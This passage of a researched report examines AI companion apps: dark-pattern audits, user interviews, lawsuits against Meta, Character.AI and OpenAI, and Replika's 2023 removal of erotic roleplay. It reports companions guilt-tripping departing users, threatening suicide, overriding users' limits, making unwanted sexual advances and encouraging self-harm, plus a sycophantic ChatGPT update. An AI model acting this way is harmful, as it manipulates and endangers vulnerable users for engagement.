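These numbers are counts of the dark patterns the annotators noticed, and an app with more screens gives them more to notice. A tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts as much as a gambling game. Ranking first therefore doesn't make Replika the most manipulative of the five. The annotators also disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, often over whether an ordinary sales technique, such as a reward for inviting friends, counted as one.

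Most of the dark patterns involved money. All five apps sold virtual currency, which obscures how much users spend and tends to leave them with a small amount they can't use. All five were also late or unclear in telling users that a feature cost money. Paradot, for example, told users that their companion was forming memories, but showed them an offer to upgrade when they clicked to see those memories. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page and had a game in which users spent currency on random cards. Paradot charged more for white skin tones for the companion than for any others. Four of the five apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe.

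Some features commercialize the user's relationship with the companion. Linky, Paradot and Replika rate this relationship in levels, and a higher level can unlock more "intimacy". Replika shows the companion behind the subscription page, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. All five apps encourage regular visits, some with daily rewards and others with notifications or messages of worry after an absence.

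Human-like design was the largest category, with 171 annotations. In 61 of them, the app implied that the companion had feelings, desires or other inner states. In 46, it presented the companion as able to act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee. Companions expressed closeness to users almost from the first message.

Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 annotations of erotic or objectifying content in Rauh and colleagues' study, and Replika for none, although they describe erotic content as prevalent. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. The tester had signed up as a man looking for a female companion, and a different profile might have produced different content.

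Near the end, the tester told each companion that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's sent a slightly reproachful message in which the character walked away, and Paradot's sent only a portrait with a blank expression. These are single replies from each app, so they illustrate the Harvard findings but add little to them.

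A walk-through of this kind cannot show how users respond to what they see, so the team searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps to get some idea. Complaints about crashes and forgetful companions were easier to find than complaints about manipulation, perhaps because people often don't notice dark patterns. The search method may also be a reason, since the team looked for reviews that resembled the study's own technical definitions.

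### Trying to end a relationship

Neither study followed a relationship that had lasted for months. Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people from seven countries for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026). All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories, mostly as screenshots of moments the researchers asked about, such as a bedtime conversation.

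Chen and Hiniker propose the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. An early example, from before chatbots, is a pop-up that makes users feel they are letting someone down by clicking "no". In companion apps, they found three broad forms: companions rushed intimacy, made users feel responsible for them, and overrode users' limits.

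One woman's companion on the app Maoxiang kept asking whether she really loved him and refused to believe her when she swore she did. He also turned conversations towards sex after she objected. Another woman's companion, on BIMOBIMO, blocked her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages. "You have to pay for more," she said. Her case is the study's most direct link between a companion's behaviour and the operator's revenue.

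Several participants found it hard to leave their companions. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam, when she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another participant wanted to quit Kindroid but went back because the animated characters seemed so alive. On Character.AI, a companion became possessive and insulting, then threatened to kill itself when the user tried to end the relationship. She has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

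The study had only 16 participants, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited them on Reddit, Discord and RedNote, approached some because they had posted about their companions, and mostly saw only the chats that participants chose to share. Some participants also valued features that the paper criticises. The man who kept returning to Kindroid said his companion, which claimed to share his experience of being autistic, was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health.

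### Did anyone design the clingy goodbyes?

Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions are "designed to hold onto their users". They inferred this from what the companions wrote, which could also have come from the language models' training on human writing, where people seldom part without some protest. Replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to a guest, were the most common kind in the Harvard audit. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a person might say goodbye ten times before leaving. The reply in which a companion grabs the user's arm could have come from romance novels and online roleplay.

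Some of Chen and Hiniker's cases fit this explanation. Six of their 16 participants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok rather than a dedicated companion app. When one of them told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. Character.AI hosted the companion and let it send that message, but the company's staff may never have read the character's description.

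However, imitation cannot explain interface features such as relationship levels, virtual currency or a shrunken "X". People at the companies built these features and could see what they did. Of the 171 human-like features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 67 were in the interface and 20 could have come from either the interface or a model. The question of imitation mainly concerns the other 84, which were in text or images that a model had generated.

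Imitation of human writing only partly explains clingy goodbyes, even in generated text. Apps built on similar technology produced them at rates from zero to 59%, and the rates should have been similar if human writing alone were the cause. Operators choose the model, write its instructions, train it further and filter its replies, and these choices probably explain much of the difference. Users' choices may explain some of it too, since the auditors picked popular characters from the screen on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users may have written some of those characters. Flourish shows that an operator can avoid such replies, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show which choice matters most.

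Training and testing for engagement could also have made clingy replies common without anyone writing them. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimising for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. They also leave open whether the designers know how common the replies are. Neither the Harvard Gazette nor Karpas quotes a response from any of the companies.

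The origin of the message makes little difference to a user who stays longer than they meant to. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, told Karpas that a dark pattern can be any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interest first. That definition, like the one Rauh and colleagues use, doesn't depend on intent. Intent matters more for blame and for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which forbids "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

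Since the Harvard team published its audit in 2025, operators can less easily plead ignorance. Any operator can send its own chatbots 200 farewells and read the replies. One that finds a rate of clingy replies like Talkie's and changes nothing has chosen to keep them, regardless of how they originated. To find out where the replies came from, outsiders would need the operator's instructions to the model, its A/B test records, and the underlying model's replies to the same farewells without those instructions. To find out whether the replies do lasting harm, researchers would have to follow real users for months. The longest Harvard experiment kept people chatting for at most 25 minutes.

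## What do company records and lawsuits show about safety and growth?

Audits can show what an app does to its users, but they seldom show what the operator knew about it or why the operator didn't change it. Leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal this. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's emails, reports and test results during a stage called discovery.

Company records and lawsuits provide evidence of varying strength. An internal document that the company accepts as genuine is good evidence of what it decided, and sworn testimony carries weight because a witness who lies risks prosecution. An allegation is only one side's version, and a settlement ends a dispute without showing who was right. A court can settle a disputed fact after hearing both sides' evidence. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, read the federal dockets and the state attorneys general's websites and found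 no such ruling against a chatbot company over a user's death or injury by October 25, 2026.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta runs a general assistant, Meta AI, and other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its staff and contractors had a rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training these chatbots. Reuters reviewed the rulebook and published its findings in August 2025. Global News carries the Reuters report under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

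Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example marked acceptable, the chatbot tells a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist.

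Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine, but removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to release the revised version.

The passages about children may have been an error, since reviewers can miss a bad example in such a long document. But staff drew fine distinctions elsewhere in it. They suggested that a chatbot asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift offer one of her holding an enormous fish instead. Staff who were that careful had probably read the passages about children too. An advocate quoted by Common Dreams said that such a policy was "not an oversight" but a system designed to normalise inappropriate interactions with minors. The published passages don't establish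 that purpose, and none of them mentions engagement or revenue.

Earlier versions of Meta's chatbot policies might reveal more. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) demanded every version on behalf of a US Senate subcommittee, and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. If one version forbade romantic talk with children and the next allowed it, someone at Meta loosened a protection and may have written down why. Meta had also known of outside concern since at least September 2023, when Senator Edward Markey wrote to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about AI chatbots.

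New Mexico's attorney general obtained better evidence of how Meta made such decisions through a lawsuit over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that the state had obtained in discovery and filed in court. In early 2024, members of Meta's child-safety staff objected to plans for romantic companions. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted rules that were based on users' choice and less restrictive than staff had proposed, but he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

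The state chose which of these company documents to file, and Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages. Meta accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and stressed Zuckerberg's instruction about younger users. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could offer a new version with parental controls. Staff had asked for an off switch almost two years earlier.

### The families' suits against Character.AI

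Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, and she alleged that the app had caused his death. He had been paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to Moen, she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, citing the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. On that reasoning, a missing protection can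 count as a defect. The ruling does not establish what Character.AI did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true.

The parties announced a settlement in principle on January 7, 2026. Garcia dropped the case on October 15 and can't bring the same claims again. Three other families' suits ended the same way that month. A plaintiff in New York described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The court record doesn't include the settlement terms.

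*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five wrongful-death settlements, which is probably an overcount. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general cited five family suits against Character.AI, but only two concerned deaths, those of Setzer and 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. The others involved self-harm or sexual conversations with minors. The families settled before any trial, so their lawyers never questioned the founders in open court about which safeguards they had considered and when.

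### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner and founders on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the defendants of "prioritizing growth and product development over guardrails". The complaint's claims are allegations, but some of the evidence behind them is public.

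Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas), had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release because of safety concerns. In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies weigh what they risk against what they could gain, and that a startup can move faster. The plan was to "launch as fast as we can". A few months earlier, he had said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want".

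Shazeer did say these things, and they show that he valued speed and knew his former employer had thought the risk too high. They don't show that he rejected any particular protection, and founders of harmless products talk much the same way. Kentucky's more specific charge concerns a February 2022 research paper on LaMDA in which both men endorsed minimum safety objectives. The state alleges that the work needed to meet those objectives was unfinished when Character.AI opened to the public seven months later.

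Until late 2025, the company accepted whatever birthdate a new user typed in without verifying it, according to the complaint. Minors who gave their real age still had limited protection. A reporter who registered as a 16-year-old found a "pro-anorexia" chatbot that urged extreme dieting.

The version filed in January had long passages blacked out, including several on usage. Attorney General Russell Coleman filed an unredacted version on October 7, 2026. A week later, a coalition of attorneys general cited some of its figures in a notice to the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports those figures. By March 13, 2025, the company had recorded over 21.6 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose holders had given an age under 18.

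Declared minors therefore held just under a tenth of the accounts, and the true share was presumably higher because some children had entered a false age. Kentucky also alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including children under 13. If so, its managers could see how many children used the app and roughly what it would cost to exclude them. No published passage shows that they calculated that cost.

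The complaint includes an unredacted usage figure that is hard to believe, taken from a press report, that users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month talking to the chatbots. The complaint also cites 20 million monthly users, which would mean about 100 minutes per user per month. The company's chief executive had claimed 80 minutes a day. The two figures may measure different things, but neither is a reliable measure of how engrossing the app was.

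In the Reuters article *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) describes other newly visible passages. They include transcripts from 2025 in which one chatbot told a user unhappy with their looks to starve, and another encouraged a user who was thinking of cutting themselves to do so. In March 2025, someone reported to the company's help centre that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. It is unclear how the chats came about, and the state doesn't give every user's age.

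The dates are the most damaging part, because all of this happened after Garcia had sued, so the company can't claim that nobody had warned it. The email, if genuine, also shows that at least one complaint of this kind reached its staff. But neither the transcripts nor the email records what managers said to one another about fixing the problem, and that evidence would be needed to support a charge that the company put growth first.

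Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has previously said that it prioritises users' safety. After Kentucky first sued, the company promised to "defend our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026), a public radio station in the state. Google has said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

By the time the transcripts came out, Character.AI had excluded minors from open-ended chats and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but transcripts from 2025 are also weak evidence of how the app behaved a year later. Researchers working with the television programme *60 Minutes* had more success in late 2025, after the company announced its changes.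 They signed up with a false age and clicked past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the 40 attorneys general behind the notice consider the company's limits on minors incomplete and easy to get around. They also object that a buyer could reverse the limits because no law or agreement requires the company to keep them. Bot Mutiny adds that several states had been negotiating binding terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. The states haven't disclosed which terms the company refused.

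### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Moen could confirm only six of those eight suits from official sources by late October. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. No court had ruled on any of the state suits when Moen checked.

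The states are relying on consumer-protection law, which generally lets them win by proving that a company misled the public. They may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as a bereaved family suing the company would. The case would then focus on what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT when it called the product safe, and the states could demand the company's internal tests and discussions of usage.

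For now, the best evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from outside the courts. The company has admitted that it released the sycophantic update of April 2025 because users liked it in tests, despite some testers' doubts. That October, according to the *New York Times*, OpenAI declared a "Code Orange" in an internal announcement, with a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. This is the clearest published case of a manager treating a safer model as a commercial problem. The newspaper didn't report that OpenAI removed any specific safeguard to reach the goal.

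### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025, three advocacy groups filed a 67-page complaint against Luka, which operates Replika, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The groups were the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project. Mills reported on the complaint in August 2026.

The groups accuse Luka of deceptive marketing, including faked testimonials, and of using manipulative techniques to sell upgrades. They also argue that its design choices exploited users' vulnerabilities. This case ties harm to revenue more directly than the others, because the alleged harm is the sales technique itself. Anyone with a phone can check some of these claims, as Rauh and colleagues did when they recorded Replika's dark patterns ten months later. Without Luka's records, it is harder to check whether the testimonials were fake.

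A complaint to the FTC is a request for the agency to act, which it can decline without explanation. It doesn't start a court case. Nobody questioned Luka under oath for the complaint about it, so the complaint contains no evidence of what the company's managers knew or intended.

### Did companies trade protections for growth?

To prove that a company traded safety for growth, a record would have to show that someone proposed a protection, that the company refused, delayed or removed it, and that growth was the reason. Most published evidence covers only one or two of these points.

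| Decision | Kind of evidence | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Meta allows romantic chat with minors | Internal document, confirmed by Meta | None |
| Meta chooses looser rules than staff proposed | Meeting summary, filed in court by New Mexico | Users' choice |
| Meta refuses parents an off switch | Employee's message, filed in court by New Mexico | A decision by Zuckerberg, not explained |
| Character.AI launches with safety work unfinished | Allegation, supported by a founder's interviews | Speed |
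| Character.AI leaves ages unverified until late 2025 | Allegation | None |
| OpenAI releases an update despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account | User ratings and A/B tests |
| OpenAI sets a goal for daily users | Press report of an internal announcement | Competition, and a safer model that wasn't connecting with users |
| Luka uses manipulative sales techniques | Allegation | Revenue |

OpenAI's April 2025 release is the closest to a proven case of trading safety for growth, because the company admits both the doubts about the release and its reason for overriding them. But managers chose the version that users preferred, and they may have believed it was also the better product. The messages from Meta show that staff asked for a protection and leaders refused it, but the only motive recorded there is a belief in users' freedom. Zuckerberg may hold that belief sincerely, though it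 also suits a company that makes its money from advertising.

Slow and careless work could explain much of the rest. But carelessness alone should also have produced some overcautious mistakes, such as chatbots that refused harmless requests or age checks that locked out adults. Lawsuits are a poor place to look for these mistakes because an overcautious chatbot is unlikely to lead to a wrongful-death suit. The cases that reach court would make the industry look lax even if it were overcautious just as often.

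The timing of the fixes is more informative because it fits the commercial incentive to make cheap changes quickly and delay expensive ones. Meta deleted the passages about children within weeks of a reporter's questions, at almost no cost. Character.AI took 13 months after Garcia's suit to bar minors from open-ended chats, a step that put nearly a tenth of its US accounts at risk, based on users' declared ages. Age checks are also harder to build than a paragraph is to delete, which must explain some of the delay. But Character.AI didn't need a new age check to restrict the 2.1 million account holders who had already said they were under 18.

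Character.AI's business was also unsustainable, by its own account, and a company in that position has a strong reason to delay any protection that drives users away. Overall, the record is more consistent with neglect, made worse by growth, than with a series of deliberate decisions to trade safety for growth. The companies released products quickly, knew of serious risks, and mostly added protections after a reporter, a grieving family or a state had put pressure on them. Proving that they acted more deliberately would require internal discussions of what they stood to lose from each protection, and hardly any of those are public apart from the messages in New Mexico's case.

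## What happened at Replika in February and March 2023?

Replika's users faced the risks of both loose limits and abrupt change within a few months. Luka sold them erotic roleplay, then removed it in early February 2023 without announcing it. On March 24, it offered some of them the old version back.

### How Luka sold erotic roleplay

Eugenia Kuyda, then Replika's chief executive, said users started the erotic roleplay, in a February 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. By her account, scripts and prewritten replies supplied about 90% of what companions said in the app's early days. Around 2018, some users began steering the generated part of the conversation towards romance and sex. Luka, which did not yet charge for the app, at first wanted to stop them, but relented after hearing from people who were disabled,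 bereaved or unhappy in their relationships.

Vice's *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023) reported that by January 2023, free users could have a Replika only as a friend. Subscribers also got erotic roleplay and "spicy selfies", which one user traced to a stock of illustrations sorted by pose and skin colour. The illustrations showed thin, large-breasted women in lingerie and never included a face. None of the women was naked, probably because Apple bans pornography from its App Store.

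Luka advertised all this on Instagram and TikTok. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* quotes ads for "NSFW [not safe for work] pics", "hot roleplay" and "chat on ANY topic". Many of the ads portrayed Replika's users as lonely people who could not form connections in the real world.

How far Luka meant to sell sex is disputed. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company emphasised sexual content once it realised this could raise subscriptions. He was running another chatbot company by then, so he wasn't a neutral witness. The same Reuters article, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), reports that Kuyda denied luring users with promises of sex. She admitted only to brief ads for "NSFW" pictures, which she did not consider sexual because the companions were not fully naked. A company representative told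 PC Gamer that a single ad about romance had run for less than two weeks. PC Gamer's writer, who had seen the campaign, thought this understated the number of ads and their reach. The subscription is stronger evidence of Luka's intent than the ads, because the company chose to charge for romance.

Meanwhile, other users were complaining that the app was too sexual. Vice's January report described dozens of one-star reviews from people whose companions had made unwanted advances. One reviewer, who claimed to be a minor, wrote that the chatbot had wanted to touch them in "private areas". Such complaints went back almost two years, but many were from that month. A rape survivor said that the app had eased her depression until her companion told her it had dreamed of raping her. She trained it to be kinder, and later found a gentleness in sexual roleplay that she had never known from a real partner.

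Vice's reporter tried the app for about a month. The companion flirted aggressively and asked for romantic roleplay while the account was still free. These advances would have advertised the paid version, whether or not Luka intended them to. They could have come from training. Users could rate each reply, and Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that Luka had trained its models "a little bit too much" on users' feedback, though she was explaining why the replies were so short.

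### What users saw in February

Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had talked to a Replika companion called Lily Rose for three years and had designated her his wife in the app. In early February she began to rebuff him. When a user suggested anything explicit, the app's companions now answered "Let's do something we're both comfortable with" or "let's change the subject".

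When a conversation moved towards sex, the filter replaced the language model's reply with a scripted line. The model itself still generated sexual advances, so one user complained that the companion tried to start intimate scenes and then refused when the user responded. The filter also caught ordinary conversation, and another user had to check every sentence for words that might trigger it. TheGamer reported that a parent had taken the app away from a non-verbal autistic daughter, who already used it with filters on, because the companion had changed and she missed her friend too much.

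Luka did not announce the removal. Users learned of it from the administrator of a Facebook group, who declared erotic roleplay "dead" and said the news came from the company. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines and other support. According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), users there were "speculating in the dark".

Kuyda wrote to users during these weeks, but her messages were vague. The blogger giovanh (2023), a fierce critic of Luka, preserved what she wrote in late January and on February 12. Vice and PC Gamer quoted her other messages.

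| Date | Occasion | Kuyda's words |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Users ask whether Luka will restrict romance | "we're not taking anything away!" |
| February 3 | Reddit reply about the sexual ads, from an account that appeared to be hers | "we tested that and the test was unfortunate" |
| About February 9 | Reddit post | "additional safety measures and filters" |
| February 12 | Statement to users | "These filters are here to stay" |
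| February 17 | Interview with Vice, on Replika's original purpose as a friend | "it never changed" |

A user who read the first four messages would have known that Luka had added filters for safety, but not that it had ended a feature they paid for. By mid-February, Kuyda was discussing erotic roleplay openly in interviews. She said it was hard to make access to unfiltered models safe for everyone, and that Luka wanted to stop at romance she called "PG-13", after the American film rating. Luka's publicists went further, saying in a statement quoted by giovanh that the company did not offer sexual interactions "and will never do so".

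For a few days it was unclear what Luka had removed. On Tuesday, February 14, some users reported that their companions had become more responsive. Vice's companion mostly deflected requests for sex that day but suggested a make-out session the next day. Luka told PC Gamer that it had fixed several bugs in the filter. The "spicy selfies" were no longer available.

Some subscribers told Vice that they got refunds. According to giovanh, Luka did not issue refunds automatically, so customers had to dispute the charge with Apple individually. Someone who bought a year's subscription in January for erotic roleplay could have lost the feature within weeks.

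### The reversal of March 24

Tong's article on Butterworth and other users appeared on March 18. On March 24, Kuyda posted on Facebook and Reddit that anyone who had joined before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that users' stories had in common the loss of their companion's personality and, with it, the relationship. She said the only way to make up for this was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

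People who had joined later did not get the choice. Luka promised them and future customers a separate app for romantic relationships, which it would build with psychologists and relationship experts.

Butterworth read the news on Reddit. He switched Lily Rose back and found her instantly sexual again. Reuters's follow-up, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, also quotes his new worry that she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers".

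Kuyda told Reuters on the Saturday that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. She gave the figure less than a day after the announcement, before many users could have heard of it, so it may not mean that few people had cared about the loss. If "eligible users" meant everyone with an old account, the total would also have included people who had stopped using the app.

Journalists then disagreed about what Luka had restored. Reuters reported that erotic roleplay was back for some users, and Vice reported that it was back for "legacy users". Business Insider first reported the same, but Kuyda told its reporter that "Replika will continue to not support any erotic content going forward", and on March 30 the outlet corrected its article to say that erotic roleplay had not returned. Mann's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'*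 reports that, according to Kuyda, the switch let older users revert to the conversational models from January.

The two versions are compatible if "support" means what Luka would advertise and develop. The January models had engaged in erotic roleplay, so restoring them brought it back in practice, as Butterworth found within minutes. Reuters also reported, citing Kuyda's post, that people who joined after February 1 would not be offered erotic roleplay, which suggests that some earlier users would be. Kuyda's wording to Business Insider let Luka return the feature to its angriest customers while telling everyone else that Replika was not an app for erotic roleplay.

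### What Replika has offered since

The separate app, Blush, was out by July 2023. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) describes it as a place for romantic or sexual chat. Mozilla's February 2024 privacy review still described the sexual features in Replika itself as available "for legacy users only".

Luka seems to have learned to keep old versions running. By August 2025 it was maintaining a language model from around 2020 for people who refused to move to a newer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), a summary of an interview. In the interview, Kuyda said that changing a companion's model after a user has established a relationship with it provokes a worse backlash than upgrading hardware does. The summary doesn't show whether this old model is the one Butterworth went back to.

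Replika still sells romantic companionship. The price listing *Replika AI Companion*, checked on December 3, 2026, gives two annual plans, Plus at $79.99 and Max at $89.99, both with calls and selfies. Its source is a page about AI girlfriends on Replika's own website. It is harder to establish how explicit a new subscriber's companion can be in 2026. One App Store reviewer complains that intimate conversation is censored even in the paid version, but the review is undated and seems to be several years old, since the reviewer asks for an upgrade to GPT-4. Rauh and colleagues' walk-through found no erotic content in Replika, but their tester did not spend months building a romance.

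### Why did Luka remove it?

On February 3, as users were beginning to notice the change, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data because the app put children at risk. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues treat the removal as a response to this order in their 2024 study of the update. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* also makes this link, which it says "seems obvious" because other European regulators could have followed and the fines could have reached tens of millions.

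Kuyda told reporters that the filter had nothing to do with Italy and that Luka had been working on it long before. Some evidence supports her. According to giovanh, sexual features had started to fail in January, and users were already asking that month whether romance was at risk. The cut-off that Luka later chose, February 1, also falls two days before the Garante announced its order, although a company might choose that date just because it is the first of the month. And the Garante's main objection was that Luka did not check ages, which removing erotic roleplay for adults in other countries addressed only indirectly.

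But she qualified her denial on The Cognitive Revolution, saying the decision wasn't necessarily connected to anything happening in the world apart from "more scrutiny towards AI". That scrutiny surely included a regulator's order against her own company.

The Washington Post connected the change to complaints that companions were sexually aggressive. These complaints, which Vice had just made widely known, gave Luka a good reason to act, but they do not explain why it also stopped roleplay that users had asked for. One man whose companion had harassed him wanted Luka to label sexual interactions clearly and let people opt in. Luka may have blocked both because it was in a hurry, since a blanket filter was quicker to build than a reliable way of telling welcome advances from unwelcome ones.

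App stores or payment companies may have pressured Luka, but no published evidence supports this. When the podcast's host raised Apple and OpenAI, Kuyda answered, "No one pressured us at all." OpenAI had banned adult content in 2021, and in February 2023 Luka was starting to offer users GPT-3 again as an alternative to its own model. That would have given Luka a reason to remove adult content first. This is an inference from the timing, however, and Kuyda said that Luka's filters were already stricter than OpenAI's.

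Reputation is the explanation closest to Kuyda's own. She mentioned the public attention on AI and setting an ethical standard as the market leader, and she disliked journalists portraying Replika as a sex bot. Tong adds that many large venture-capital firms avoid pornography. By Tong's account, Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content, although the company said it had never supported such content. Kuyda described Replika as profitable and self-funded for years, so it had less need to please investors. But two of its board members worked for venture firms, and neither answered Reuters's questions.

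Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Luka had already begun to restrict sexual content for reputational and safety reasons, and that the Italian order made it go faster or further. Internal messages from January 2023 could confirm or refute this, but none are public.

Luka does not seem to have removed the feature for short-term profit. Kuyda admitted to "a small revenue dip" and said that an openly adult Replika could have made tens of millions of dollars a month. The full loss was probably larger than the dip, since she said this roughly two weeks after the change. People on annual plans had already paid, so Luka would not learn how many of them it had lost until their renewals came due.

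### Three faults that critics often merge

Selling erotic roleplay to vulnerable people, withdrawing it, and withdrawing it without notice are separate acts that call for different remedies, though critics of Luka's conduct often treat them as one offence.

The way Luka sold erotic roleplay would be objectionable even if the company had never changed anything. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that her customers included widowers, disabled people and people hiding their sexuality, and that those who signed up were often more emotionally vulnerable than others. She said Luka had even cut back its mental-wellness advertising to avoid attracting such people. Yet Luka aimed its sexual ads at lonely people, and its companions made advances to users who had not asked for them and whose ages Luka had not checked. Many adults valued the feature itself, and Kuyda said that products like it should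 exist, built by someone else.

Whether Luka was wrong to withdraw the feature depends on its reasons. An operator that discovers its product is harassing rape survivors and propositioning children has to be free to stop it. But the reversal weakens Luka's safety argument. If nobody could make the unfiltered models safe in February, they were no safer in March, and Luka restored them based on when people had joined, which has no bearing on their age or fragility. Unless Luka checked ages in some other way, a 15-year-old with an account from 2022 would have qualified, while a 40-year-old who joined on February 2 would not. The rule makes sense as compensation, because only the earlier users had lost anything.

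The lack of notice is the hardest part to defend, because it was wrong even if removing erotic roleplay was right. Kuyda could not claim that the reaction surprised her. Luka had once stopped letting users choose a profile picture for their companion, and she recalled that outcry as "insane" and almost as loud as the one over erotic roleplay.

Her denial that the Italian order prompted the removal makes this worse for her. If Luka had planned the filter long before February 3, it was already planning it in late January, when she assured users that Luka was taking nothing away and the company was still selling them annual subscriptions. For giovanh this amounts to fraud. But she may have been thinking only of the larger language models Luka was about to move everyone to, since she called the coming change "an upgrade". If the order did prompt the removal, her assurance could have been sincere,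 but her later denial was misleading.

Luka also had a way to soften the change. In February it was already testing a switch that let users choose between two language models, and one user asked in an open letter why a similar switch could not preserve the old companions. Luka introduced such a switch six weeks later.

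## What did the Italian data protection authority decide about Replika?

In February 2023, the Garante, the Italian authority that enforces the European Union's law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), banned Luka from using Italians' data. It fined the company €5 million in 2025 and then opened an inquiry into how Luka trains its language model.

### The order of February 2, 2023

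The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), is based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Processing covers almost anything a company does with data, including reading and storing it. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so in practice the order closed Replika in Italy.

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, signed the order alone. The authority normally decides as a panel, but its rules let the president act when a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting. Such an order lapses unless the panel ratifies it within 30 days. The panel evidently ratified this one, because it later treated the order as still in force.

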